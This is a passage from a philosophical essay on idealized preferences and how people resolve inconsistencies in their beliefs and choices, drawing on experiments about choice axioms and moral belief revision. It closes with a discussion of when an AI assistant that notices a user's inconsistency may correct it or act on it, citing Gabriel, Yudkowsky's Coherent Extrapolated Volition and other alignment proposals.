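Two conflicting attitudes can be incomparable, meaning that neither is stronger and they aren't equally strong either. Suppose Yusuf's oldest friend asks him to recommend her for a job that wouldn't suit her. He thinks he should be loyal to her and honest with the employer, and he can't say that either matters more to him. If the two were exactly tied, any small addition to one side would decide the question, such as learning that the employer had once done him a favour. But Yusuf learns of the favour and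 is as torn as before. Giving his attitudes numbers would therefore misdescribe him, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

An account can respond by counting only what all the best repairs have in common. In Ana's tie, both repairs keep A and F, so she definitely believes that she would have to save a child in front of her and that the charity works. But the repairs differ on whether she must give to the charity, which is the question she wanted to answer. The account could instead let her choose between them. Even if she chose thoughtfully, she would be forming an informed preference rather than finding out what it already was.

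### What people give up in experiments

In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested which attitude people revise when a principle conflicts with a judgment about a case. They report that most people strongly agree that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Nearly everyone also thinks it is wrong to kill one patient and use his organs to save five others.

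In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged a series of short stories. The last story for one group was the organ transplant, which the control group never saw. Everyone then rated the principle about saving lives, mixed in with five other statements, by moving a marker along a line from complete disagreement to complete agreement. The line had no numbers, so people couldn't easily repeat their answer later. About six hours afterwards, 67 of them came back and rated the principle again.

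Among participants who returned, those who had read the transplant story agreed with the principle less than the control group did. The difference was 0.79 standard deviations right after the story and 0.59 six hours later, both medium to large effects.

The second experiment had 117 usable participants. Horne and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen member of the control group would agree with the principle more than a randomly chosen reader of the transplant story. If the story had no effect, the figure would be 50%. It was about 82% immediately and 80% after the delay. For participants who rated the principle only after the delay, it was 67%. Horne and colleagues infer that people revise the principle while thinking about the case, even if nobody asks them about the principle.

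The delay makes it less likely that the story merely upset people for a few minutes, but six hours is a short time, and about two-thirds of those who started each experiment didn't come back. It's also unclear what the participants revised. Horne and colleagues accept that some may not have taken "whatever means necessary" to include killing a patient. Those people would have learned what the principle implied, and might have agreed all along with a version that excluded killing.

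On average, the principle lost support, while most people condemned the killing. That doesn't show that the principle was the mistake. A convinced utilitarian would say that the participants should have changed their minds about the surgeon instead. Some philosophers argue for distrusting the principle because people accept false generalizations too easily. Many people agree that all ducks lay eggs, for example, although they know that male ducks don't. This is a better reason to doubt the principle than its low entrenchment, because it concerns how people come to accept such statements.

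Other experiments suggest that reasons hardly change people's moral judgments. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, asked people to choose between two options in moral dilemmas. The participants then read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and chose again. Most kept their first choice whatever they read, though those who read only opposing reasons changed it slightly more often than those who read only supporting ones. Participants also rated the reasons for their own side as better. Ahmadi (2019), in *Ineffectiveness of Rational Reasons in Changing Moral Decisions*, reports similar resistance in a study in Iran.

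In a later study of 3,001 people, Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2020) found that many participants who kept their position became more confident in it after considering reasons on both sides (*Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*).

These results are compatible with those of Horne and colleagues, whose participants could move a marker some way towards disagreement without reversing their view. In the 2018 study, a choice counted as changed only if the person switched from one option to the other. The transplant story also brought out a conflict between two things that participants themselves believed, whereas a reason that a researcher supplies for the other option may conflict with nothing the reader believes, so she can reject it without giving anything up. In both sets of experiments, people mostly kept their judgment about the particular case.

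In *Can arguments change minds?*, Dutilh Novaes (2023) accepts that much evidence suggests arguments are not very good at changing minds, and thinks we have to consider the setting in which people encounter them as well as their quality. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets military funerals and denounces gay people. According to Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, she left in 2012 after people she had befriended on Twitter questioned the inconsistencies in her views. She says their friendliness made her lower her guard, but that she might never have changed her mind without the arguments.

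Moral judgments can also change for no apparent reason. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants judged the same dilemmas on three occasions. Those who changed their judgment between the first and second occasions were more likely than others to change it again by the third. Few of the changes came from people who said they had thought more about a dilemma or discussed it with someone. If Ana's entrenchments vary in the same way, she might give up B on Monday and C on Thursday, and we would need a reason to treat either day's choice as what she really thinks.

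### Idealized selves that disagree

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this sort of indeterminacy affects idealized values in general. If people had a fixed list of aims in their heads, we could add to their knowledge and check that the list stayed the same. But a person's actual attitudes are tangled, and on the view he criticizes, idealizing them determines what her values are, so we can't require the idealization to leave her values unchanged.

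Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself whose brain is the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. He says the result is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he can't explain its appeal to an ordinary human. He warns the ordinary Joe that creating a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or he may have turned into an alien whose wishes no longer have anything to do with Carlsmith. Carlsmith doubts that there is any fact about which of these is true.

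In his other example, which doesn't require an enormous brain, a novel turns most of its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or logical errors. A woman who cares about other people learns that it would convert her too. If she read it, she would think it had opened her eyes, but now she regards it as a kind of brainwashing. We can't decide whether her idealized self has read the novel by asking which of these views is correct, because on this theory the idealized self's attitudes determine what is correct for her. The order of her experiences might matter too, since the novel might not convert her if she had first spent a year looking after a sick friend.

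Requiring full information is one way to choose an idealization without consulting the person's attitudes, but information alone doesn't resolve conflicts between the things she wants for their own sake. We could instead use the way of reflecting that she now favours, but she may be torn about that too, or it may lead her astray. If we ask what way of reflecting she would favour once idealized, we need to know how to idealize her first. Her approval of the process afterwards isn't enough, because someone brainwashed into caring only about making paperclips would approve of the brainwashing for leading her to make more of them.

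Carlsmith allows that a person's possible idealized selves may agree about a lot. None of the plausible versions of him wants to spend its resources on eating bricks, so he can call doing that a mistake even if those versions disagree about the puppies. But where idealized selves disagree, he thinks the person has to decide which of them to listen to, and that no fact about what she would want can settle the choice.

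One of Carlsmith's readers replied that we can narrow the range by idealizing in small steps instead of jumping from an ordinary person to galaxy Joe. A person can begin with an improvement she already trusts, such as getting away from an emergency to have time to think. The slightly improved person then chooses the next improvement, and so on. Carlsmith agrees that it is reasonable to defer to this version of idealization. It excludes brainwashing unless the person would accept it beforehand, and it lets the woman decline to read the novel.

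The same reader concedes that the method becomes much less useful once the most obvious problems are resolved, because it is then hard again to decide which improvements are best. Even the early steps involve value judgments, since they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

A person can also approve of every step and still dislike the result. The woman who refuses the novel might agree to read a mildly cynical essay. That essay makes her a little more cynical, so she agrees to read a harsher one, and after twenty essays she is the egoist she had refused to become. We could prevent this by requiring her original self to approve of the final result too. But then people could also veto changes that correct them. The restaurant owner, for example, might refuse to compare the wage deductions with her principle because she suspects she would have to stop making the deductions.

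If Ana finds beliefs B and C equally hard to give up, small steps can still help. A month of thinking, or a conversation with her aunt, might make one of them easier to give up, and she would trust the result because she chose how to reach it. But she might approve of every step and still find both beliefs equally hard to give up.

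## Do people treat their own inconsistencies as mistakes?

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage two choices, and Savage's answers broke a rule of his own theory of choice. The choices had the structure shown below, but with much larger sums. Someone draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 100, and the number determines what each option pays.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
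|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, safe | €50 | €50 | €50 |
| Choice 1, risky | €0 | €250 | €50 |
| Choice 2, safe | €50 | €50 | €0 |
| Choice 2, risky | €0 | €250 | €0 |

Many people take the safe option in choice 1 and the risky option in choice 2. But within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever option a person takes. If she ignores those tickets, the two choices are identical. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, she should therefore take the safe option both times or the risky option both times.

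Savage made the pair of choices that his principle forbids, then reversed one of them when he saw the conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, quote his comment that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. Someone who takes the risky option in choice 1 and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain €50, whereas in choice 2 she would probably have won nothing anyway.

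Savage's response suggests a test of whether people regard their own inconsistencies as mistakes. In the fullest version, participants say which rules they want their choices to follow, and then make choices that are likely to break those rules. The researchers show them each conflict, and the participants can then change the choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it is.

### Six rules of choice

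Economists call the rules axioms, because theories of rational choice start from them. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested these six:

| Rule | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If you choose A from A, B and C, you also choose A from A and B | You choose a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, so you still choose it when the $7 lottery isn't available |
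| Stochastic dominance | You choose a lottery that gives you a better chance of reaching every amount | You choose a 60% chance of $10 over a 50% chance of $10 |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C | You choose $5 over a 50% chance of $9, and that over a 10% chance of $30, so you choose the $5 over the 10% chance of $30 |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third lottery doesn't change your choice | You choose $5 over a 60% chance of $10, so you choose a 50% chance of $5 over a 30% chance of $10 |
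| Branch independence | Changing a part that two options share doesn't change your choice | You take the safe option in Savage's choice 1, so you also take it in choice 2 |
| Consistency | If you choose A over B once, you always do | You choose $5 over a 60% chance of $10 today, so you choose it again tomorrow |

Transitivity is the rule that Nora broke with her three cottages, which exposed her to the money pump.

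### Early studies

In 1968 MacCrimmon gave people choices designed to make them break several such rules, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that many economists at the time expected reasonable people to follow the rules once someone had explained them properly. But the early studies were small and offered weak incentives or none. The experimenter also often guided the conversation, so participants who changed their answers may simply have been giving in to an expert who told them they were wrong.

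Slovic and Tversky obtained a different result in 1974. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Savage's, then showed them arguments for and against their choices. Few people changed their choices to fit the principle. Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment in 2024 with many more people and real money. Bayle and colleagues report that violations again persisted after people had read Savage's argument, and that a 2025 study by Humphrey and Kruse had a similar result.

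*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024) reports that Humphrey and Kruse's participants broke the principle systematically only after reading the arguments. Allais's argument may have given some of them a reason for an exception that they hadn't considered before.

### Asking people to choose their rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't want an expert to tell people which rules to follow, so they asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted before giving them any lotteries. Colored circles stood for the lotteries. A person could have a rule determine a choice for her, and if that choice was selected for payment, she would get the resulting lottery. For example, if she had asked for transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, she would get A instead of C. If she hadn't asked for the rule, she would choose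 between A and C herself.

People might ask for a rule just because a researcher offers it, or to save effort. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck added an opposite for each of the six rules. The opposite of transitivity says that if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose C over A. They also added six meaningless rules to make the pairs less obvious. Participants saw all 18 rules in random order and had to spend at least 30 seconds on each.

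The participants then made 33 lottery choices, which the researchers had picked because people in earlier studies often broke the rules on them. Whenever a person's choices conflicted with a rule she had asked for, she saw the rule and the choices on one screen, with an explanation of what the rule would have chosen. Participants faced about six such conflicts on average. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person would abandon it once she understood what the rule and her choices implied. They measure this by whether she makes the two consistent.

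The last three columns below cover only violations by people who had asked for the rule. In the few remaining cases, people changed their choices in some other way, usually without removing the conflict.

| Rule | Wanted the rule | Wanted its opposite | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed the choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 12% | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Stochastic dominance | 90% | 9% | 49% | 21% | 29% |
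| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Independence | 83% | 14% | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 15% | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Consistency | 85% | 5% | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| All six | about 85% | 11% | 37% | 13% | 47% |

Wanting a rule didn't help people follow it. People who had asked for a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't asked for it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So most people's violations conflicted with a rule they had said they wanted.

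When people resolved a conflict between a rule and their choices, they changed their choices to fit the rule 79% of the time. They did so only 36% of the time with the opposite rules, which suggests that they weren't just obeying whatever rule was on the screen. But that is still a sizable share of cases in which people replaced sensible choices with ones that fit a rule designed to be unattractive. In seven of 16 conflicts with the opposite of stochastic dominance, they changed their choices to fit a rule that always picks the worse lottery.

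Nielsen and Rehbeck then ran a shorter online study of independence alone, with 500 people. This time 75% wanted the rule and 25% wanted its opposite. When people's choices conflicted with independence, they changed the choices in 31% of cases and dropped the rule in 24%. For the opposite of independence, the figures were 31% and 22%. People liked independence better in the abstract, but they were no more willing to change their choices to fit it than to fit its opposite. The online result gives little support to the view that violations of independence are mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck say that noisier answers online may have made the two rules look more alike, and they don't claim that violations of the axioms are mistakes in general.

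### Saving for retirement

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used choices that matter more in most people's lives. They asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement, where each outcome was an amount they could spend every year from age 65. Many questions presented the same choice in two ways. For example, one version might offer a 50% chance of entering a second lottery that is won half the time, and another a 25% chance of the prize. According to the rule called reduction of compound lotteries, this difference shouldn't matter.

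When a student answered the two versions differently, she saw both answers together. She could say that it made sense to choose the same in both or to choose differently, and she could change either answer, both or neither. Unlike in Nielsen and Rehbeck's test, the students didn't have to endorse any rule beforehand.

Benjamin and colleagues also showed students pairs of answers that were already consistent. If students were changing their answers just because someone had asked about them, they should have changed these too. Among the 237 students who returned for another session two to four weeks later, 46% of inconsistent answers led to a revision, compared with 1.9% of consistent ones.

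For the same 237 students, inconsistencies between differently presented choices fell from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4% by the end of the second session, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. When a student's choices ran in a circle, the researchers let her rank the options or decline to, so she didn't have to produce an order she didn't believe in.

Inconsistencies with one rule, unlike the others, didn't decline even after several rounds of reconsideration over two sessions. Benjamin and colleagues call this rule irrelevance of background counterfactuals, and it says that things that might have happened, but didn't, shouldn't affect a choice. For example, a woman choosing between a safe and a risky pension might choose differently if she had narrowly missed a much larger one, although her two remaining options are the same. The students had the same opportunities to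 remove these inconsistencies as the others, so it seems likely that many thought what might have been was relevant. This also makes it harder to explain the other revisions as an attempt to please the researchers, since students who wanted to look consistent could have changed these answers too.

The choices were hypothetical, and nearly all the students were between 18 and 22. They may have been more willing to revise a plan for an imaginary retirement than they would be to move their own savings.

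### Taking the rules one at a time

Bayle and colleagues found that 55 of 86 papers citing Nielsen and Rehbeck use the study as evidence or motivation for treating violations of the rules as mistakes. They therefore went back to the original data to test, for each rule separately, whether people revised their choices to fit the rule more often than to fit its opposite. They found good evidence of this only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

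A follow-up experiment tested independence of irrelevant alternatives on 451 new participants online. People again preferred the rule to its opposite, broke it just as often whether or not they had chosen it, and were more willing to correct their choices to fit it. The effects were smaller than in the original study. The new experiment didn't test transitivity, so the evidence about it still comes only from the original 110 participants.

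Some of the results for the other four rules are more negative than others. People changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with consistency, as often as for any rule. But few of them had asked for its opposite, which left only seven conflicts for comparison, and there were only eight for the opposite of branch independence. With so few cases, even a real difference would be hard to detect. The doubts about stochastic dominance and independence are stronger, because people left nearly half of those conflicts alone and changed their choices in only about a third.

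### Violations that people stand by

The latest version of Herweg, Hippel and colleagues' paper (2026) gives the strongest evidence on the other side. They gave 237 people at the University of Bonn four rules: stochastic dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of consistency that requires a person to treat two lotteries alike if they give the same chances of the same amounts. They left out the opposite rules and called each rule a "choice assistant". In the final stage everyone could revise everything, including those who had rejected a rule and those who had never broken one.

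They call a violation a mistake if the person ends up both wanting the rule and following it, and intentional if she ends up not wanting the rule and still breaking it. They call every other pattern unclear, such as when someone still wants the rule but keeps breaking it.

With 237 people and four rules, there were 948 cases to classify. In 59% of them the person never broke the rule, and in another 16% her behavior was unclear. In the remaining 25%, she broke the rule and her final answers had a clear meaning. About 70% of these violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes. The 70% applies to only a quarter of the cases, but it still suggests that most violations are intentional, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's results give the impression that most are mistakes.

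| Rule | Wanted the rule at the start | Intentional, among all clear violations | Intentional, among people who had wanted the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 82.7% | 45.3% | 12.8% |
| Transitivity | 68.4% | 73.2% | 43.4% |
| Consistency | 54.4% | 75.0% | 45.0% |
| Branch independence | 39.7% | 90.6% | 62.5% |

### Why the studies disagree

The last column of the table explains a good part of the disagreement. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had asked for a rule and then broken it. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their data in the same way, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule.

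Both ways of counting are legitimate, but they answer different questions. If the question is whether people accept the rules in economics textbooks, Herweg and colleagues are right to include a man who rejects branch independence and breaks it. But his choice isn't evidence about whether people treat their own inconsistencies as mistakes, because it was consistent with his own view.

The two studies also classify people who change nothing differently. If someone declines a rule, breaks it and then leaves all her answers alone, Herweg and colleagues classify her violation as intentional, although she may only have been tired or bored. They can count it as a mistake only if she changes a choice. In about 71% of the cases they call intentional, the person had not wanted the rule at the start either. They reply that in the other 29%, people actively dropped a rule they had wanted, which is hard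 to explain by fatigue.

Fatigue could affect Nielsen and Rehbeck's results too. Their participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced one for a given rule and 40% the last time, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, in which people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves and met more conflicts, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

The opposite rules, which prescribed the reverse choices, may have made the ordinary ones look more sensible by contrast. Benjamin and colleagues raised the related concern that presenting a simple rule implicitly argues for it, while nothing on the screen gave people a reason to reject it. Branch independence appealed to 82% of people in Ohio and only 40% in Bonn, where there were no opposite rules. But Herweg and colleagues also used different pictures, explanations and labels, so we can't tell from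 this comparison how much the opposite rules contributed.

The way researchers display the lotteries can also give people a reason to break a rule. Herweg and colleagues used this choice, among others:

| Lottery | Tickets 1–18 | Tickets 19–38 | Tickets 39–80 | Tickets 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but A gives a 42% chance of €9 and B only a 38% chance. Stochastic dominance therefore requires choosing A. But anyone who chooses A and draws ticket 90 gets nothing and sees that B would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with a similar choice, 42% of 90 people chose B.

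Someone who chooses B to avoid that regret may not be making a mistake. If getting nothing after missing €30 is worse for her than simply getting nothing, the table leaves out part of what she cares about. Once we include it, A no longer gives her a better chance of every outcome, and her choice doesn't conflict with the rule.

Herweg and colleagues tested how much the display mattered by giving another 112 people the plainer format that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used. It lists each lottery's prizes and their chances, but not what the other lottery would have paid on the same ticket. Nobody broke stochastic dominance in this format, because it was easy to see which lottery was better. But people still broke the other rules, and the share of clear violations that were intentional stayed high, at 83% for transitivity, 71% for consistency and 87% for branch independence. So the display affected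 whether people broke some of the rules, but it doesn't explain why they stood by their violations. This also counts against regret as the main explanation, since the plainer format made it hard for people to see what they might regret.

### Disagreeing or not understanding

A person who keeps breaking a rule may reject it or may not see how it applies. Nielsen and Rehbeck admit that they can't reliably distinguish the two, but their results for stochastic dominance suggest that misunderstanding is common. Stochastic dominance was the most popular rule, and it is hard to see why anyone who wants money would object to a better chance of getting more. Yet when people's choices conflicted with the rule, they left 49% of the conflicts unresolved and dropped the rule in another 21%.

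People were least likely to revise their choices to fit stochastic dominance, independence and branch independence, all of which Nielsen and Rehbeck explained using mixtures of lotteries. Bayle and colleagues think people may fail to recognize violations of these more demanding rules even when someone points them out. This would explain why people were most likely to revise their choices to fit transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, since neither requires a person to combine probabilities.

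Some people who understand a rule well still reject it. In the online study, Nielsen and Rehbeck gave participants a test of cognitive reflection, with questions whose obvious answer is wrong. People with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop the rule (36% against 17%). People with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27% and 30%). If everyone who thought carefully accepted independence, we would expect the more reflective people to choose it over their original choices more often.

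People who changed their choices to fit the rule also decided faster than those who dropped it, taking 28 seconds on average before their first click instead of 41. They may have been surer of the rule, or may have trusted it without thinking much. One participant said afterwards that the choices that conflicted with the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had ended up settling all of them by following the rule. For someone like this, the revision settles a question that was still open, so calling it the correction of an error is a stretch.

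Asking people for their reasons would help separate disagreement from misunderstanding. Benjamin and colleagues asked some of their students to explain in their own words why they had or hadn't revised their choices. If a person can say what a rule requires, identify which of her choices breaks it, and explain why she would make an exception, she disagrees with the rule. If she can't, neither keeping her choices nor revising them tells us much about whether she accepts the rule.

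### Freedom and equality

Moral values are harder to test in this way, because it is less clear what counts as a conflict. In his self-confrontation experiments, the psychologist Milton Rokeach presented people's rankings of freedom and equality as conflicting. But a woman who ranks freedom near the top of her values and equality near the bottom hasn't contradicted herself. She may think that both are good and that freedom is much more important.

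She would have a real conflict if she also believed that everyone is equally entitled to freedom, and had ranked equality low because she was thinking only of her own freedom. Pointing out the gap might then make her notice this. But it might also make her move equality up the list because she worries that she looks selfish. Even if she still ranked it higher a year later, we wouldn't know which had happened, since embarrassment can also have lasting effects.

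Researchers could check this by adapting Nielsen and Rehbeck's control rules. They could point to a gap between two largely unrelated values, such as freedom and cleanliness, and present it as equally troubling. If people closed that gap just as readily, their revisions would reflect the pressure of being confronted more than their views on freedom and equality.

### From revised choices to an ideal

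Benjamin and colleagues connect their experiment to idealized preferences by assuming that a person's reconsidered choices are closer than her first ones to what she would choose with full deliberation and no errors of thought. They admit that this might be false, because removing some obstacles to good judgment while leaving others can make a judgment worse. They found no sign of this, since further rounds of reconsideration within a session didn't undo the effects of earlier ones, but two laboratory sessions are far from full deliberation.

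The experiments bear most directly on Rosati's proposal that an idealization has authority for a person only if she would care what she would want under those conditions. Many people seem to care whether their preferences are transitive, even though they lose nothing in the laboratory by leaving circular preferences uncorrected. Their caring is a better reason to include transitivity in their ideal than economists' approval of it, but it is not a reason to impose transitivity on someone who understands the rule and rejects it, however few such people there are.

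Popularity also can't show that a rule is correct. Most people asked for stochastic dominance, and most people in Bonn declined branch independence. A philosopher who defends branch independence could say the people who declined it haven't thought about it enough, but she would have to show what they missed. Otherwise, she could dismiss any result she disliked.

These results may not extend to moral beliefs. When Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants resolved a conflict, they usually kept the rule and gave up their judgment about the case. Readers of the organ transplant story instead kept their judgment about the case and became less sure of the principle. Entrenchment could explain the difference. Few people feel strongly about whether to take a 20% chance of $10 or a 40% chance of $6, but nearly everyone is sure that a surgeon mustn't kill a patient for his organs. The restaurant owner's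 principle and her wage deductions could each be much more entrenched than a choice between two lotteries, so we can't infer from the experiments which she would give up.

Even a successful revision leaves open which preference was mistaken, because a person can break a circle of preferences by reversing any one of them, and the experiments would count any such reversal as a correction.

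## Is an assistant that points out an inconsistency correcting a factual mistake?

Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people conflicts in their choices during a single session. An AI assistant can do this every day, using whatever a user has told it about her plans and values. It could tell Ana that her four beliefs about saving children can't all be true, or tell her brother that he is wrong about the charity. Both remarks would help someone get things right, but perhaps in different ways. Any difference matters most when the assistant acts for a user as well as talking to her, because it may then have to guess what she would want if she saw her mistake.

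### Proposals for what AI should follow

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel lists six things that an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behavior reveals, her informed preferences, her interests, or moral values. These can conflict. The woman who wants to borrow €10,000 for a kitchen might instruct an assistant to fill in the loan application, although her informed preference is not to borrow. Gabriel describes informed preferences as what a person would want if she were both rational and informed. This ideal includes reasoning, but the word "rational" doesn't specify how much.

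*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) makes a much more ambitious proposal about what a superintelligent AI should aim at. In its first example, Fred must choose between two boxes. He wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that in one sense Fred wants box B, since he would have chosen it if he had known one simple fact. He calls what a person wants in this sense their "volition". The well-informed Fred is so close to the real one that we say "Fred wants box B" without noticing that we have predicted the choice of an imaginary person.

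Fred's mistake is like that of the man with the petrol, but Yudkowsky's definition goes well beyond such cases. He wants the AI to work out what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had also developed further in one another's company. Each part changes a person in a different way:

- Knowing more gives Fred the fact about the diamond.
- Thinking faster also includes thinking better. Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, he would see a simpler way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.
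- Being more the person one wishes to be can remove an emotion. Fred wants to kill a man called Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
- Developing together means that the AI also predicts how people would influence one another, instead of imagining each of them thinking alone in a padded cell.

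In a later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky asks for even more reasoning. People would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments. Ana would certainly discover her conflict under those conditions, but they don't determine which belief she would give up.

In the 2004 document, Yudkowsky calls self-contradiction "muddle". A person is muddled, for example, if he would complain about not getting a banana but wouldn't want it once he had it. Muddle makes a person's wishes count for less, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. If a question is too chaotic to settle, the AI should leave it open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. This caution is sensible, although it also gives less influence to people who are torn for good reasons, such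 as Yusuf when he has to choose between loyalty and honesty.

Yudkowsky sets a much stricter limit on what people may do for one another. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". A friend shouldn't act on a prediction that Fred wouldn't readily accept, because people predict badly and like to interfere in someone else's life for that person's own good. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. But an assistant that books trains and edits speeches is more like the friend, because it knows only part of a user's life and can easily ask her what she thinks.

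Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, ask for much less reasoning. They propose several limits on how AI systems may change what people want over months or years. One limit concerns the beliefs that affect what a person wants. At each step of an interaction, the system may not act in ways that are expected to move those beliefs further from what the evidence supports. It may improve a user's factual beliefs where it has reliable evidence. Kanwal and Tran say explicitly that this limit covers factual error and not moral disagreement.

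Kanwal and Tran deal with inner conflict separately. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. The system measures how strongly these layers favor different actions, adds up the conflict over time and keeps the total below a threshold. For example, a man might try to earn more to support his family, but work so much that his family life suffers. Kanwal and Tran suggest that he may need to revise his goal at work so that it serves his family again. But most of the measures they propose would show the same improvement if he stopped caring about his family. They also limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, which could rule this out, depending on where the designers set the limit.

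The borrower's mistake about her debt would fall under the rule about factual error, since she miscalculated a sum of money. The rule doesn't apply to Ana's belief that she needn't give, because that is a moral belief.

### Five inconsistencies

Lucia is planning a trip for next spring. She tells her assistant that her passport was issued in June 2016, lasts ten years and is valid until June 2027. The assistant replies, "A ten-year passport from June 2016 would have run out in June 2026. Could you check the dates?" She checks and finds that it was issued in 2017.

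Ben wants to be at his father's birthday dinner in Lyon at seven. He misreads the timetable and asks the assistant to book the 17:30 train. The assistant tells him that this train arrives at 20:10 and that the 15:30 would get him there at 18:10.

Grace asks for a version of her speech that is at most 300 words and includes all six of her stories in full. The assistant answers, "The stories alone come to 450 words. Would you rather drop some of them or have a longer speech?" Grace decides to drop two stories and speak for a little longer.

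Ana mentions the charity while planning her spending for the year. The assistant says, "You've told me that you'd be required to pay €4,000 to save a child in front of you, and that distance makes no difference. This charity saves a child for €4,000. Do you still think you aren't required to give?" Ana says she needs to think about it.

The fifth case comes from *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025). An assistant called PAL suggests holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote to Sally. She asks about their carbon footprints and then prefers Malaga. PAL reminds her that she has previously preferred places with better-value hotels, which would favour Lanzarote. Sally replies that sustainability matters more this time, because the weather will be gorgeous and she will hardly be in the hotel.

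| Case | Must something be false? | Do the user's ends stay fixed? | What can the assistant assert? | May it act on the repair it predicts without asking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucia's passport | Yes, at least one of her beliefs about it | Yes | That the dates don't fit, and which is wrong if it has the evidence | Yes, for a small correction that the evidence supports |
| Ben's train | Usually his belief that the train arrives in time | Yes | When the trains arrive | Only if he asked for any train that arrives in time |
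| Grace's speech | No instruction is false, but she probably believes wrongly that she can have both | Yes, though she must compromise between them | That both are impossible | Yes, for a draft that she can reject |
| Ana's beliefs | Yes, if moral beliefs can be true or false | Not necessarily | That A, B and F rule out C, and that F is true | No |
| Sally's holiday | No | She keeps both but decides how much each counts | Prices, emissions and what she chose before | No, unless she has said how to weigh them this time |

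Ben's case changes if he knows when the train arrives. Perhaps he dreads the dinner and would be glad to miss the first hour. His plan still defeats the goal he stated, but he has no false belief about the train, so repeating the timetable won't help. The assistant could ask whether he means to arrive late, which gives him a chance to say that his goal has changed.

Grace's instructions can't be false, because an instruction doesn't describe anything. But if she gave both because she thought they were compatible, the assistant corrects that belief by counting the words. She can't learn from the count whether brevity matters more than the stories, but she might be able to work that out from her purpose. For example, if the organizer will switch off the microphone after two minutes, she has to be brief.

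### Acting on a predicted repair

Yudkowsky lists several things a helper could do for Fred: advise him to ask for box B, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, destroy box A, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him make his mistake so that he learns to be more careful. Nearly all of these could get Fred the diamond, but they don't all let him find out that he was wrong. If the helper moves the diamond, Fred gets it but still believes that he guessed correctly.

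An assistant faces a similar choice when it could correct the date Lucia put on a form without telling her. If it has a scan of her passport, it can safely fill in the right date and mention the change. It should still ask before paying for a new passport, even if it is sure she needs one. The assistant should consider how big the step is and how easily the person can undo it, as well as whether the facts are clear. Buying Ben a ticket he can't return is a bigger step than writing a draft for Grace.

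Ana's case is different even if the assistant can predict her perfectly. Suppose it knows that after a week's thought she would give up C and send the charity €4,000. The money is hers, so the assistant would be entitled to send it only once she had decided to give it. She hasn't yet, and predicting that she will doesn't entitle the assistant to send it now, even to save her a week. The evidence makes the assistant's correction of Lucia's date right whether or not Lucia has thought about it, but no similar evidence about the charity shows that Ana should give up C instead of A or B.

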